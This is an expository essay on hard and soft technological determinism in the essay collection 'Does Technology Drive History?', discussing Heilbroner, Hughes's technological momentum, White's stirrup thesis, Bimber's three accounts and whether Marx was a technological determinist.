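# Hard and soft technological determinism in "Does Technology Drive History?"

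## The book and its scale from hard to soft determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman (1999), in their *Introductory essay* to a reader on the social shaping of technology, called it the dominant account of technology in newspapers and other mass media. One of their examples is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a leading microchip doubles in a fixed period. Commentators treat this doubling almost as a law of nature and tell readers how the resulting computers will change their lives.

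Most historians of technology reject that picture. In *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), an essay collection edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx for MIT Press, a group of them try to work out exactly what they are rejecting and how much of it is worth keeping. The book grew out of a 1989 workshop at MIT and has thirteen essays by twelve contributors. The economist Robert Heilbroner has two, a reprint of his 1967 article "Do Machines Make History?" and a new chapter that reconsiders it. All twelve contributors worked at US universities and most were historians. Brian Martin, who reviewed the book from the University of Wollongong in Australia, thought that this narrowed its view. Seven chapters contain substantial case studies, and five of them draw on US history. Martin also found too much about the market and too little about the state, and noted that Rosalind Williams, the only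 woman among the contributors, was the only one to mention gender.

The title is short for the question of how far a society's technology determines its politics, economy, social order and culture, and by what means. The modern debate starts from Karl Marx's statement that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". This is a weak foundation for a theory because, as MacKenzie (1984) points out in *Marx and the Machine*, Marx wrote it as an aside in a discussion of economic concepts, and its claim about feudal society is historically doubtful. The work of the historian Marc Bloch suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand mills because central water mills made it easier to extract dues.

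MacKenzie also saw that the sentence conflates two claims. One is that machines make history, meaning that technical change is the most important cause of social change. The other is that technical change has no social causes. A person can reasonably accept the first claim and still think that markets and armies determine which machines get built.

### The two ends of the scale

The contributors define technological determinism in similar terms, but some definitions are stronger than others. In the passages Martin collects, Merritt Roe Smith describes a belief in technology as "a key governing force in society", which leaves room for other forces. Michael L. Smith, another of the historians, includes in his definition the idea that innovation follows an "inevitable" course. *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism* (Hess, 2015) quotes the editors' introduction, in which an invention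 takes on "a life of its own" once people have introduced it into society.

Smith and Marx then divide the idea by where it places the power to bring about change, a division Conley summarises in the course notes *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*. In hard determinism, technology itself has this power. Once people have the machine, its social results are unavoidable, and their wishes affect at most the timing. In soft determinism, technology is still a strong influence, but it acts within social, economic, political and cultural conditions that also shape it. People can therefore change the outcome by choosing what to build and how to design it, or by changing those conditions.

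Hard and soft are the ends of a scale, and most positions lie between them. Each condition added to a claim makes it softer. "Steam power produces capitalism" is very hard. "Steam power produces capitalism wherever there is wage labour and private credit" is softer. "Steam power strengthened factory owners in a country where the law already favoured them" is softer still, though steam power still has a substantial causal role.

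The verb "determine" covers a similar range. MacKenzie, following the critic Raymond Williams, notes that it can mean to compel, as when an authority determines a matter, or to set limits. If technology determines society by setting limits, it rules out some arrangements, but people can still act within those limits and push against them. MacKenzie thinks this reading fits another of Karl Marx's remarks, that people make their own history but not under circumstances of their choosing.

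Hess faults some scholarly uses of determinism for explaining historical change by a single cause and for treating technology as something that arrives from outside society. Soft determinism, as the editors define it, avoids both faults. The scale therefore measures both how much historical change technology causes and how far society has shaped the technology beforehand, and an author could be hard on one and soft on the other. MacKenzie and Wajcman, for example, think that determinism as a theory of society addresses a good question but often gives an oversimplified answer, and that it is mistaken as a theory of where technology comes from.

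Of the contributors, Heilbroner is nearest to the hard end, but even his 1967 article confines the argument to capitalism, and by Martin's account his new chapter retreats to a "soft determinism" in which technology and society act on each other. Martin takes this mutual interaction to be the standard position in the book. Thomas Hughes is near the middle with technological momentum, his term for the growing resistance to change of large technical systems as they mature. Thomas Misa, also in between, holds that determinism looks plausible in a broad view but not when the details are examined. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a blog review of the whole collection, reports that he recommends studying middle-sized institutions, where both directions of influence are visible. Philip Scranton is closer to the soft end because he would replace general determinisms with "local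 determinations" that hold in some places and not in others. Peter Perdue, writing about farming, finds that no single factor explains his cases, and Richard Bulliet, writing about pre-industrial inventions, finds that social barriers kept a useful device from being adopted. Bruce Bimber would rather drop the word "determinism" from the debate than find a place on the scale.

Nobody in the book defends the hard end of the scale without qualification, and the thinkers who usually represent it come from outside the book. According to Swer, Smith's chapter names Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner as the leading determinist thinkers. Ellul, a French critic of technology, fits the label fairly well. The Frailest Thing (2011) places him and Leo Marx at opposite poles on human agency. In its account, Ellul holds that technicians in thrall to the technological system really make the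 state's decisions about technology, and that a moral principle counts only if it is consistent with that system.

Winner is harder to classify. As MacKenzie and Wajcman present his argument, a technology may suit one kind of social order better than another, depending on the society that adopts it. He thought plutonium-based nuclear power might increase the pressure for state surveillance to prevent theft, and so erode civil liberties. This claim is soft by the editors' definition because it concerns pressure in particular circumstances. MacKenzie and Wajcman add that the forecast did not come true, partly because natural uranium stayed plentiful. Winner's case illustrates Swer's general objection to sorting the participants into two opposed camps.

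Social constructivism lies beyond the soft end of the scale. It holds that social groups and their interests decide how people design, understand and use technologies. Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch developed its best-known version, which starts from "interpretative flexibility", the idea that different groups may understand the same device so differently that they disagree even about whether it works. Bijker argues that machines work because the relevant social groups have accepted them. MacKenzie and Wajcman think this underplays the material world, but they agree that historians should explain why a machine works rather than assume it succeeded because it worked.

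They take one illustration from Eda Kranakis's study of two designers of suspension bridges. James Finley, an American, wanted to earn money by licensing his patent to local builders who knew little mathematics. He set the sag of the bridge at between a sixth and a seventh of its span to simplify their calculations. Claude-Louis Navier, a salaried French state engineer who hoped for promotion as a mathematical scientist, designed his bridge to display deductive mathematics. Their careers and customers influenced their designs. But some bridges built to Finley's patent collapsed, which social agreement could not prevent. The study also covers only why the bridges were designed as they were. A soft determinist could accept all of it and still ask how the bridges affected the towns on either side.

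Readers have disagreed about how constructivist the collection is. The Frailest Thing, in a reply to a reader, said that it leans decidedly that way. Martin complained that, apart from a footnote by Williams, only Hughes discusses Bijker, Pinch and their colleagues, and that he uses them mainly as a foil. Both can be right, because most of the contributors explain technology by social causes but few of them engage with the school that developed this approach into a theory.

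### The stirrup and feudalism

The standard example of a hard claim is the medievalist Lynn White's account of the stirrup. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change*, as Walton summarises it, White traced mounted shock combat, and from it the feudal system, to this one device. White argued that the saddle already held the rider from the front and back, and that the stirrup added support from the sides, so a horseman could strike hard without falling off. In a passage that Tedium (2022) quotes, he says that the fighter's hand no longer delivered the blow but "merely guided it", since the force now came from the horse. In his account, this way of fighting was very effective but also very expensive, because it took long training, armour and war horses. A society could keep it up only by reorganising itself around an elite of mounted warriors, to whom it gave land. That arrangement was feudalism,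 which, according to *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, many historians already placed among the Franks in roughly the eighth century.

White wrote that the stirrup made shock combat possible "immediately, without preparatory steps". In the usual retelling of his argument, the later steps follow with the same necessity, so that the stirrup produces a social order.

MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that White's story of the stirrup is better taken as a parable. They argue that the stirrup was not enough to bring about feudalism by itself, since it did not do so in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. It may have done so among the Franks, but only because the decline of European trade had left land as the only reliable source of wealth, and because land could be seized and given to knights. They add in a note that even if White had the sequence right, the driving force was military competition,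 because societies that adopted shock combat and feudalism defeated those that did not. Without dangerous neighbours, a society might have kept using the stirrup only as an aid to riding.

A soft determinist can accept all these points and still hold that the stirrup mattered. Without the secure seat it gave riders, there would have been no shock combat of the kind White describes, and rulers would have had one less reason to grant land to horsemen. The English case refutes the claim that stirrups produce feudalism, but not the claim that they made it more attractive to rulers who had land to give and enemies to fight. MacKenzie and Wajcman, citing Smith and Marx, also say that the failure of hard determinism does not rule out soft determinism.

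One country that doesn't fit can refute the hard claim but not the soft one, so a historian who makes the soft claim has to show how much the stirrup added to the other causes. Without such an estimate, soft determinism comes close to the claim that technology matters, which hardly anyone denies.

### William James's "hard" and "soft"

The words "hard" and "soft" come from an older argument about free will. Doyle recounts that the American philosopher William James coined both terms in an 1884 address to divinity students at Harvard. The address was titled "The Dilemma of Determinism", and the book's subtitle, "The Dilemma of Technological Determinism", adds one word to that title.

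In *The Dilemma of Determinism*, James defines determinism as the doctrine that the parts of the universe already laid down fix what all the other parts will be. He asks his audience to imagine that he walks home by Divinity Avenue, that time then goes back ten minutes, and that, with everything else the same, he takes Oxford Street. A determinist must say that one of these two walks was always impossible. Hard determinists accepted the consequences and spoke openly of fatality and the bondage of the will. Soft determinists believed in the same fixed future but called it freedom, for instance on the grounds that a person who acts without external constraint is free. Philosophers now call that position compatibilism. James thought it "a quagmire of evasion" because it changed the vocabulary without addressing the real question of whether anything else could have happened.

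James's soft determinism is therefore full determinism plus the claim that it is compatible with freedom. Smith and Marx use "soft" to mean that technology only partly determines history. Hard and soft technological determinists thus disagree about what causes what, whereas James's two kinds of determinist disagree only about what to call it. James also allowed no middle ground between determinism and its denial, so his terms could not mark the ends of a scale.

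Readers who apply the older meaning of "soft determinism" to the newer debate will make at least two mistakes. They will think Heilbroner's later position is that machines have fixed the future and people should regard themselves as free anyway, when he means that technology and society act on each other. They will also think James's charge of evasion applies to Heilbroner, although it is not evasive to claim that technology has a partial influence.

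The two debates are also logically independent. Someone can believe that every event has been fixed since the beginning of time and that climate or religion has shaped societies far more than machinery has. Someone else can believe that the steam engine made industrial capitalism unavoidable, but that each mill owner was free to choose which street to take home.

### Determinism as fact and as belief

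The essays mix the question of whether technology determines history with the question of why so many people believe it does, and the two need different evidence. The Frailest Thing's review draws this distinction from the opening chapters. Merritt Roe Smith and Michael L. Smith both look at popular American images, particularly the lithographs of the printmakers Currier and Ives, in which railways, steamships and telegraph lines carry civilisation across the continent. Merritt Roe Smith traces the faith behind such images to the Enlightenment. According to Assimakopoulos (2022), he argues that this faith took hold readily in America because the founders looked to mechanical technology for liberty and for moral and material improvement. Williams and Leo Marx return to the belief later in the book, and Williams concludes that people, not machines, create technological determinism.

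A lithograph of a locomotive is good evidence of what Americans hoped the railway would do, but not of what it did. Similarly, Bulliet's cases of inventions that failed to spread count against determinism as a theory of history, but they cannot explain why the theory is popular. Martin, drawing on John Staudenmaier's closing chapter, gives some reasons why historians who have long rejected determinism still have to argue about it. The wider culture, especially in the United States, keeps promoting the idea of progress through technology, and corporations often pay for histories of the technologies they sell.

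The belief can also have effects whether or not it is true. Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, historians quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), wrote that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". MacKenzie and Wajcman describe how people who think technology changes of its own accord ask how to adapt to it rather than how to shape it, which removes a large part of how they live from politics. If enough people think this way, few will resist the technology, and its course will look inevitable.

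## Heilbroner, Hughes and the historical cases

*Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967), the older of Robert Heilbroner's two essays, is the book's main defence of determinism as a fact about history. Heilbroner starts from Karl Marx's line about the hand-mill and the steam-mill. He finds two claims in it, that technology develops in a fixed sequence and that the technology of each stage imposes a certain social order on the people who use it. He sets aside weapons, the influence of radio and television on political attitudes, and the texture of daily life, and asks only whether medieval technology brought about feudalism and industrial technology brought about capitalism.

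### The fixed sequence

Heilbroner believes that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society cannot reach the steam-mill before it has passed through the age of the hand-mill, or nuclear power before it has lived with electricity. He applies this only to societies that want to develop a technology of production. He also distinguishes inventing a machine from using it on a large scale. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy, so Heilbroner does not count it as an early arrival of steam power.

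Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question, but he offered three pieces of suggestive evidence. First, inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, as if they were working along one frontier of knowledge. Inventions with the same function also come in clusters, and he cited the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying. Second, technology seems to make no sudden leaps. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, for example. Third, technology seems predictable, since many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what it will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

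This evidence fits several paths of technological development about as well as it fits one. The 21 means of flying are different routes to the same goal, and they may have appeared at about the same time because many people wanted to fly. Technology that advances in small steps can still go in different directions. People's willingness to make forecasts doesn't show that the forecasts are right, and Heilbroner cites a catalogue of mistaken ones in a footnote.

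Simultaneous invention can also have social causes. The historian Thomas Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes how iron hulls and electric motors disturbed ships' magnetic compasses just as longer firing ranges were making gunnery errors more serious. By the eve of the First World War, several inventors, among them the American Elmer Sperry, had introduced a gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect. They arrived at the same device because earlier changes to ships had created the problem and an arms race had brought in money for solutions.

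Heilbroner gives two deeper reasons to expect a sequence. People in any age can build only what their stock of knowledge allows and what their workshops can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, who manufactured early steam engines, had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder, and industrial steam power became possible only once there was a metalworking trade and the beginnings of a machine-tool industry. Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator was "born too soon". Many industries must also be able to adapt when one key product changes. This requires specialised firms, which need a large stock of capital, and capital accumulates slowly.

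These constraints are more persuasive than the evidence, but they establish only an order of prerequisites. If the steam engine needs accurate iron casting, casting has to come first. But a society with good foundries might never build steam engines, or might build something else next. Heilbroner concludes only that a "roughly ordered progression" is plausible enough to deserve empirical study.

The claim also does not address design. Hughes retells Louis Hunter's history of American steamboats, in which Robert Fulton's company tried to use Hudson River-type boats on the Mississippi. These had efficient low-pressure engines and long, deep hulls. By 1818 local builders had overtaken them with broad, shallow boats whose high-pressure engines wasted fuel but were light, tolerated muddy water and burned cheap local wood. Both kinds of boat belong to the age of steam, so the example does not contradict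 Heilbroner's sequence, but stages this broad predict very little about what anyone will build.

### What machines require of workers

Heilbroner's claim about society is narrower than Marx's. He holds that a technology requires a particular kind of labour force and a particular organisation of work. The hand-mill required craftsmen, who could work at home or in a small shop at hours that varied with the season, whereas the steam-mill required less skilled operatives, who had to be at the factory whenever the machinery was running. Supervision also changed, from a master with his men to a manager with a workforce, and more intricate processes required more elaborate controls.

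Heilbroner's argument does not show that technology produces capitalism. The Soviet Union called itself socialist and used much the same machines as the capitalist countries, so Heilbroner thinks Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. For the same reason, he predicts that the society of the computer will have technicians and bureaucrats, but not whether capitalists or commissars will run it.

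He also sees that historians can easily overstate a machine's influence. Japan had women office workers but hardly any typewriters, which counts against engineers' claim that the typewriter brought women into offices. Designers also consider workers' education and the cost of labour, so a machine partly reflects the workplace it seems to create. An obvious next question is whether steam power required the factory hierarchy or whether owners chose machines that suited the hierarchy they wanted. Labour process theory, which studies how employers organise and control work, addresses this question, and Martin complains that the book never mentions it.

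Heilbroner then makes three concessions. Some societies invent much more than others, and he admits that scholars know very little about why. Governments and markets influence what people invent. Interchangeable parts did not catch on in France and England, where there was neither government nor market interest, but succeeded in America mainly because of government support, high labour costs and the absence of guild traditions. A new machine also has to suit existing institutions, so employers with plenty of cheap labour have little use for one that saves labour. These concessions make technology a factor "both acted upon by and acting on the body of society" rather than the prime mover of history.

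Heilbroner keeps a strong role for technology in one period, Western society since about 1700, and gives the market as the mechanism. Private owners competing for profit had a reason to apply inventions to production. Their separate decisions spread new machines through the economy without anyone directing the process, while laissez-faire ideas discouraged governments from softening the effects. From the middle of the nineteenth century, science added a further push. To people living through this, technology felt like an impersonal force. He therefore calls technological determinism a problem of "high capitalism and low socialism", a time when technical change is rapid and the means of controlling it are still rudimentary. He includes any socialism that aims to maximise production or minimise costs, so his argument applies slightly more widely than Martin's summary suggests, which limits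 it to capitalism.

On this account, much of the power machines have over society comes from an economic system, and a society could reduce that power by changing the system. Heilbroner expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

In the 1967 article, Heilbroner recommends "soft determinism" by name, a phrase he borrowed from William James, who had used it for something else. If Martin is right that Heilbroner retreats to soft determinism in his second essay, "Technological Determinism Revisited", the change is mostly one of emphasis, because the 1967 article already included mutual influence between technology and society as a qualification.

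### Technological momentum

In Hughes's account, technology and society influence each other, and which influence is stronger depends on the age of the technology. According to the summary of his chapter in The Frailest Thing, social constructivism best explains young systems and technological determinism best explains mature ones.

For Hughes, an electrical system includes turbines, dynamos and high-voltage lines, as well as the utility's managers, engineering schools, investment banks, regulators and public opinion. Many features of a young system are still undecided. Thomas Edison built his system on direct current, and the industry later adopted alternating current. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, a commentary on Hughes's 1983 book *Networks of Power*, there is good reason to think that direct current could have won with suitable breakthroughs.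 Press coverage, finance and the outlook of the engineering schools all affected the result.

Then the system grows, and people commit themselves to it. Manufacturers build factories for its specialised parts. Engineers learn its methods, and colleges teach them to the next generation. Banks and investors put money into equipment they cannot easily use for anything else. Customers buy appliances that work only at the local voltage. All these people stand to lose if the system changes, and a rival technology has to be good enough to cover the cost of replacing everything that fits the old one. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's idea, adds that early technical choices shape an organisation's culture until its members no longer explore alternatives. Its example is the private car in the United States, which led to remote suburbs and the dismantling of public transport. Most American cities are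 now too spread out for buses and trolleys to be practical again.

Hughes's best-known case is the supply of electricity in London and Chicago early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations and low costs. Greater London, according to Hughes, had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations, 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies. A Londoner might use one kind of electricity to make toast, another at the office and a third to read by in the evening. Costs were high, and Londoners used little electricity.

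Hughes traces the layout of London's electrical supply to Parliament, which had regulated supply since 1882 in ways that protected the authority of parishes, vestries and counties. A system that crossed their boundaries would have escaped their control. The Institution of Electrical Engineers protested that these boundaries were "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". British engineering was not to blame, since the stations were small but well designed, and their owners could buy American and German equipment. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* reports that the layout in turn held back London's industry while Chicago's output grew rapidly.

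The London case is strong evidence that politics can shape a young technology, and weaker evidence for momentum. Once dozens of utilities had bought incompatible equipment, joining them would have been expensive, as Hughes's theory predicts. But much of the resistance to a unified system came from local governments that had existed for centuries before electric power, so long-established law and custom also helped keep the system divided.

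Momentum is also difficult to measure. A mature system may last because changing it would be too expensive or because most people are still content with it, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. The most informative cases are those in which people with real power tried to change a system and either failed or succeeded at great expense. Even so, under the theory change is expensive but not impossible, so it is a form of soft determinism in which technology constrains people more as the system ages.

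### Ploughs, printing blocks and wheels

Hughes and Heilbroner mostly discuss industrial societies. Two other contributors, Peter Perdue and Richard Bulliet, test determinism on earlier ones, and Martin thinks they provide the book's best case studies against simple determinism.

The deterministic account of medieval farming comes from Lynn White, who also wrote the history of the stirrup. As Hughes retells it, peasants moving north from Italy found that their light scratch-plough, drawn by two oxen, did not work in heavy, wet soil. They adopted a wheeled plough that cut and turned the earth but needed eight oxen. Few families owned eight, so villagers pooled their animals, merged their land into large open fields and let a village council decide when to plough and plant. White saw this as the origin of the manor. He knew that historians and archaeologists had found many places where the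 heavy plough did not lead to this system, but he considered this development typical.

Perdue compares medieval Western Europe with China and with eighteenth-century Russia. According to Martin, he shows that no model with a single driving force, whether technology, population or class structure, works for these cases. He proposes an "equilibrium" model, in which several factors reinforce each other. This counts against the claim that a farming technology by itself produces a social order, and equally against historians who would put population or class in technology's place. It does not count against the claim that technologies appear in a fixed sequence, because Perdue's point concerns how farming techniques affected rural society, not the order in which they appeared. It is also compatible with a softer version of White's account, in which the heavy plough was one of the mutually reinforcing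 factors.

Bulliet examines three inventions in Islamic societies: block printing, the harnessing of horses and wheeled transport. In Martin's summary, social barriers kept all three out of the mainstream culture. The horse harness could make a large difference to farming. White credited the new harness and the nailed horseshoe with making the horse a better farm animal than the ox in northern Europe. Hughes repeats White's figures that a horse did 50 per cent more work per second than an ox and could work an hour or two longer each day.

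These cases refute the idea that a useful device will spread because it is useful. They do not refute the claim that technology affects society, since a device that few people adopt has little chance to change society. They are also compatible with the fixed sequence as Heilbroner states it, because he allows for inventions that nobody turns into a working technology and for machines that do not suit existing institutions.

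Wheeled transport fits Heilbroner's argument less well. *Land Transportation*, an encyclopedia article, notes that some of the world's earliest evidence of wheeled vehicles comes from Mesopotamia, around 3000 BCE, but that people in the regions the Arab armies invaded in the seventh century CE had largely given them up. Another reference article, *Communication of Ideas*, summarises Bulliet's wider explanation, which is that a new camel saddle helped nomads to dominate settled areas and that carrying goods by camel then cost about 20 per cent less than carrying them by wagon. The two articles disagree on timing, since *Communication of Ideas* has wagons disappearing after the Muslim conquest and *Land Transportation* has them already rare before it. Either way, a society abandoned what looks like the more advanced technology for a cheaper one, and cost was at least as important as any social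 barrier. This weakens Heilbroner's image of a single avenue of advance, though it doesn't contradict his claim about the order of invention.

Neither author tests Heilbroner's claim where he thinks it is strongest. Medieval manors, Chinese farms and Islamic caravan routes all lie outside the Western market economy since 1700. They are good evidence against a determinism that covers all of history, which Heilbroner does not defend. The American cases that fill most of the book's case-study chapters fall within his limits, and Martin's complaint that the contributors neglect the state matters most for these cases. If governments were responsible for much of what looks like the effect of the market, Heilbroner's mechanism is incomplete even in the country that suits it best. His own example of interchangeable parts, which American government money helped to establish, suggests that it is incomplete.

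### Large-scale and small-scale history

The disagreement may be partly about scale. Thomas Misa finds determinism plausible in broad histories but not in close studies. As The Frailest Thing reports, he also thinks close studies miss large trends and the social consequences of technical change, so he recommends an intermediate level "between the firm and the market or between the individual and the state". Philip Scranton, with his idea of local determinations, prefers to stay with the particular case.

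Historians have found it hard to combine the levels of analysis. Brey (2003) observed that technology studies works mostly at the small and middle scales, that theories of modernity work mostly at the large scale, and that the two are difficult to link. Misa (2009), in *Findings follow framings*, still called for strategies to move between the levels.

The pattern that Misa describes has two possible explanations. Determinism may be an illusion created by viewing history from a distance, because an account that leaves out the failed designs and near misses makes the outcome look inevitable. Or the large-scale pattern may be real even though nobody was forced into any single decision, just as an insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down in a year but not which ones. To defend the second explanation, a determinist needs to identify a mechanism that turns free local choices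 into a predictable overall result.

Allan Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), proposes one. To see how scholars use the term, he first took the 20 highest-ranked Google Scholar results for "technological determinism" from each of three leading journals in the field, 60 references in all. In his account, scholars mostly use it to dismiss certain kinds of claim. That suggests the idea is unpopular among specialists, but not that they are right to reject it. Little seems to have changed since. In 2026, *Technology and Society* still described the view that society shapes technology as the reigning paradigm among scholars.

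Dafoe's mechanism is military and economic competition. Suppose many states are free to choose their own technologies and institutions, and some choices bring more wealth or military strength than others. The states that chose well conquer or outgrow their rivals, or the rivals copy them to avoid this. Eventually most of the surviving states have similar technologies and the institutions needed to run them, even though each could have chosen differently. Historians would therefore find real choices when they studied cases closely, but would still see a direction over the whole period. The same reasoning appeared in the debate over the stirrup.

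This gives the state the central place that Martin found missing from the book. It also makes determinism conditional again, because Dafoe's version depends on rivalry, as Heilbroner's depends on markets. Where rivals are weak or far away, societies should have more freedom to choose their own course. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* gives some support to the first step of the argument. It argues that competition among states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed the spread of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion. But Dafoe also needs the adopters to become alike in other ways, and the paper's argument about adoption does not establish this.

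Competition may also leave more than one winning design. Hughes summarises Donald MacKenzie's research on American missile guidance, a field under about as much military pressure as any. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued the greatest possible accuracy, partly because it was good at solving that kind of problem. Other laboratories and manufacturers, working with government agencies, put reliability and cost first. The accuracy of the missiles later influenced the strategic aims that planners set for them, so one laboratory's preferences had effects at the scale where competition should have cancelled them out. This weakens a reply that a defender of Dafoe could make, that the Cold War made missiles of some kind nearly unavoidable and that guidance was a detail.

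## Bruce Bimber's three accounts

Heilbroner's determinism depends on markets and Dafoe's depends on rivalry between states, so it is fair to ask whether claims with such conditions should be called determinism. The political scientist Bruce Bimber came to this question through a dispute over whether Karl Marx was a technological determinist. In "Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism", a 1990 article that he reworked as his chapter in the book, he argued that scholars disagreed because they meant different things by the term. He identified three meanings, which he called norm-based, logical sequence and unintended consequences accounts. In the 1994 chapter he renamed the first two "normative" and "nomological" (from the Greek word for law).

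### The dispute over Marx

Shaw (1979), in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, argued that Marx was a technological determinist, which most commentators deny. Shaw relied mainly on Marx's preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, which distinguishes a society's productive forces from its relations of production. In Shaw's reading, the productive forces are tools, raw materials and labour-power (people's capacity to work). The relations of production cover how people work together and who owns the tools and the product. Productive forces grow until the existing relations prevent people from making full use of them. People then replace those relations in a period of social revolution, and law and politics change as well. Feudalism, for example, gave rise to productive forces that it could not use effectively, and the early entrepreneurs who tried to use them undermined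 the feudal system.

Marx only hints at why the relations should give way. In Shaw's reconstruction, people are rational and do not want to lose what they have gained, so they change their institutions when these get in the way of production. Shaw quotes an 1846 letter in which Marx wrote that "men never relinquish what they have won". Classes will disagree about what should change, but over time the advantage lies with the class that has both an interest in suitable new relations and the capacity to bring them about.

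The first volume of *Capital* also contains good evidence against this reading. In it, Marx describes the arrival of large-scale machinery as a case of social relations shaping technology, and he mentions inventions that gave employers weapons against rebellious workers. Shaw can accommodate this, since he grants that Marx allowed influence in both directions and claims only that the productive forces decide the outcome in the long run. The philosopher G. A. Cohen proposed another reading in 1978. He took Marx to be giving functional explanations, in which a system of ownership exists because it helps the productive forces grow, much as birds have hollow bones because these help them fly.

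Shaw noticed that some of his opponents objected to the word "technological" and others to "determinism". Bimber's test has a condition for each word.

### Normative, nomological and unintended consequences accounts

*Questioning Technological Determinism through Empirical Research* (Webster, 2017) reports that Bimber considers the normative account the most common. It concerns the standards by which people make decisions. Engineers and managers aim for efficiency and productivity, which is harmless as long as they also have to answer to ethics and politics. But if a society stops asking what the efficiency is for, these standards replace its other values, and people who hold the normative account then describe technology as dominating society. Ellul's work fits this account well. According to Webster, he thought technology could distort the ends people set for it and bend its users' will.

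In the nomological account, technology causes social change according to laws of nature. One technical development leads inevitably to the next, and each forces society to adapt, regardless of what people believe or how they govern themselves. The Frailest Thing cites Heilbroner's 1967 article as the representative example.

According to the unintended consequences account, even people who plan carefully and responsibly cannot predict or control all of a technology's effects, and to that extent the technology is autonomous. Webster mentions schools that adopted digital tools for teaching and found that they also made it easier to cheat and to play games in class. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) discusses this problem under the heading of "technological drift", in a separate section from the one on technological determinism, so Winner had already drawn part of Bimber's distinction.

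The accounts are easier to tell apart when applied to a single case. In 1973, the anthropologist Pertti Pelto published a study of what happened to the Skolt Sámi, a reindeer-herding people in Finland, after they began to use snowmobiles. Dafoe reports that the machines undermined an egalitarian herding culture. The three readings that follow illustrate Bimber's categories and are not Pelto's findings.

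On a normative reading, the herders began to judge their work mainly by speed and output. They saw a family with a faster machine as a better herding family, and the community no longer considered how equal it should be when making decisions. To support this reading, a researcher would need evidence of how herders justified their choices before and after the snowmobile arrived.

On a nomological reading, snowmobiles were bound to make any herding people that adopted them unequal, whatever its customs or decisions. This reading would be false if even one herding community with snowmobiles had stayed equal by sharing them or by helping its poorer families pay for fuel.

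On an unintended consequences reading, the herders wanted an easier way to travel and gather their animals, and no one expected them to lose their equality as a result. To test this, a researcher would need to know what people predicted when they bought the machines. The reading could be true even if a community elsewhere had avoided the same result, because it concerns what the Skolt Sámi knew rather than what was possible.

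All three readings could be true of the same village, or only one might be. If a historian wrote that the snowmobile "determined" the fate of the Skolt Sámi, readers would not know which reading to check.

### The two-part test

Bimber then asks which accounts are both technological and determinist. He takes the two words literally. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, quotes his definition of technological determinism, in which the state of technology and the laws of nature together permit "only one future course of social change". Swer breaks this down into two claims:

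1. Laws, and not human will, determine history.
2. Technology plays a necessary part in the process.

Bimber also takes "technology" in the second claim to mean artefacts, physical made objects such as machines.

The normative account is neither deterministic nor technological. It locates the power in norms, which are attitudes that people hold and could give up. If a parliament decided to put safety or equality above efficiency, the supposed rule of technology would weaken, although every machine would still be there. Norms are also not artefacts, and a bureaucracy without any advanced machinery could value efficiency above everything else.

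The unintended consequences account fails because an unpredictable outcome is not necessarily unavoidable. Even if nobody can foresee what a new machine will do, several outcomes may be possible. The account also fits rather badly with classical determinism, which suggested that someone with enough knowledge could predict the future. Unforeseen effects are not unique to technology either, since taxes, wars and constitutions have them too.

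Only the nomological account meets Bimber's criteria for technological determinism. On this account, laws fix the outcome, and machines are essential to how those laws operate on society.

The test depends on the narrow definition of technology. A broader definition would also include production methods, skills and organisations. Hughes's electrical systems, for instance, contain managers, banks and regulators as well as dynamos. If such a system changed a city, the regulators were among the causes, so the claim that technology changed society partly means that one part of society changed another. A sufficiently broad definition makes the claim almost impossible to refute, since hardly anything that affects society would fall outside "technology".

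A drawback of Bimber's approach is that it excludes the sense of "technology" that many supposed determinists use. Swer distinguishes technology as artefacts, as large systems that include people, as a body of knowledge or way of reasoning, and as a whole outlook on reality. He finds that writers called determinists usually analyse systems, while their opponents, who see technology as a neutral instrument, usually analyse artefacts. Ellul, for example, used "technique" for the pursuit of maximum efficiency in general. Bimber's approach would fault such writers for failing to show that machines alone fix the course of history, which they never set out to show.

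### The verdict on Marx

Bimber concludes that, by this standard, Marx was not a technological determinist. Shaw, who argues that he was, thinks the most important productive force is probably labour-power, which includes skills, knowledge and experience. He therefore calls "technological determinism" "a slight misnomer" for Marx's theory and thinks "productive-force determinism" would be more accurate. Bimber considers the misnomer serious, because a theory in which human skill is the most important force does not depend essentially on artefacts.

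Marx's position on human will is harder to judge. He writes in the preface that people enter relations of production that are "independent of their will", which sounds like the first half of Bimber's definition. A weaver born in a factory town, for example, does not choose to live under capitalism. But Shaw explains the change from one set of relations to another by people's general desire to keep their productive gains, which he regards as a rough empirical generalisation about humankind. On his reading, history has a predictable direction because people's wants are fairly constant. This is a kind of determinism that works through human will, whereas Bimber's definition requires laws that operate independently of it.

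Shaw and Bimber therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Shaw could accept that Marx fails Bimber's test and keep the whole theory under another name. He thinks the real danger is reducing Marx to the modest claim that historians should not ignore technology. Bimber's verdict does not commit anyone to that, because a theory of history can be bold without being technological determinism.

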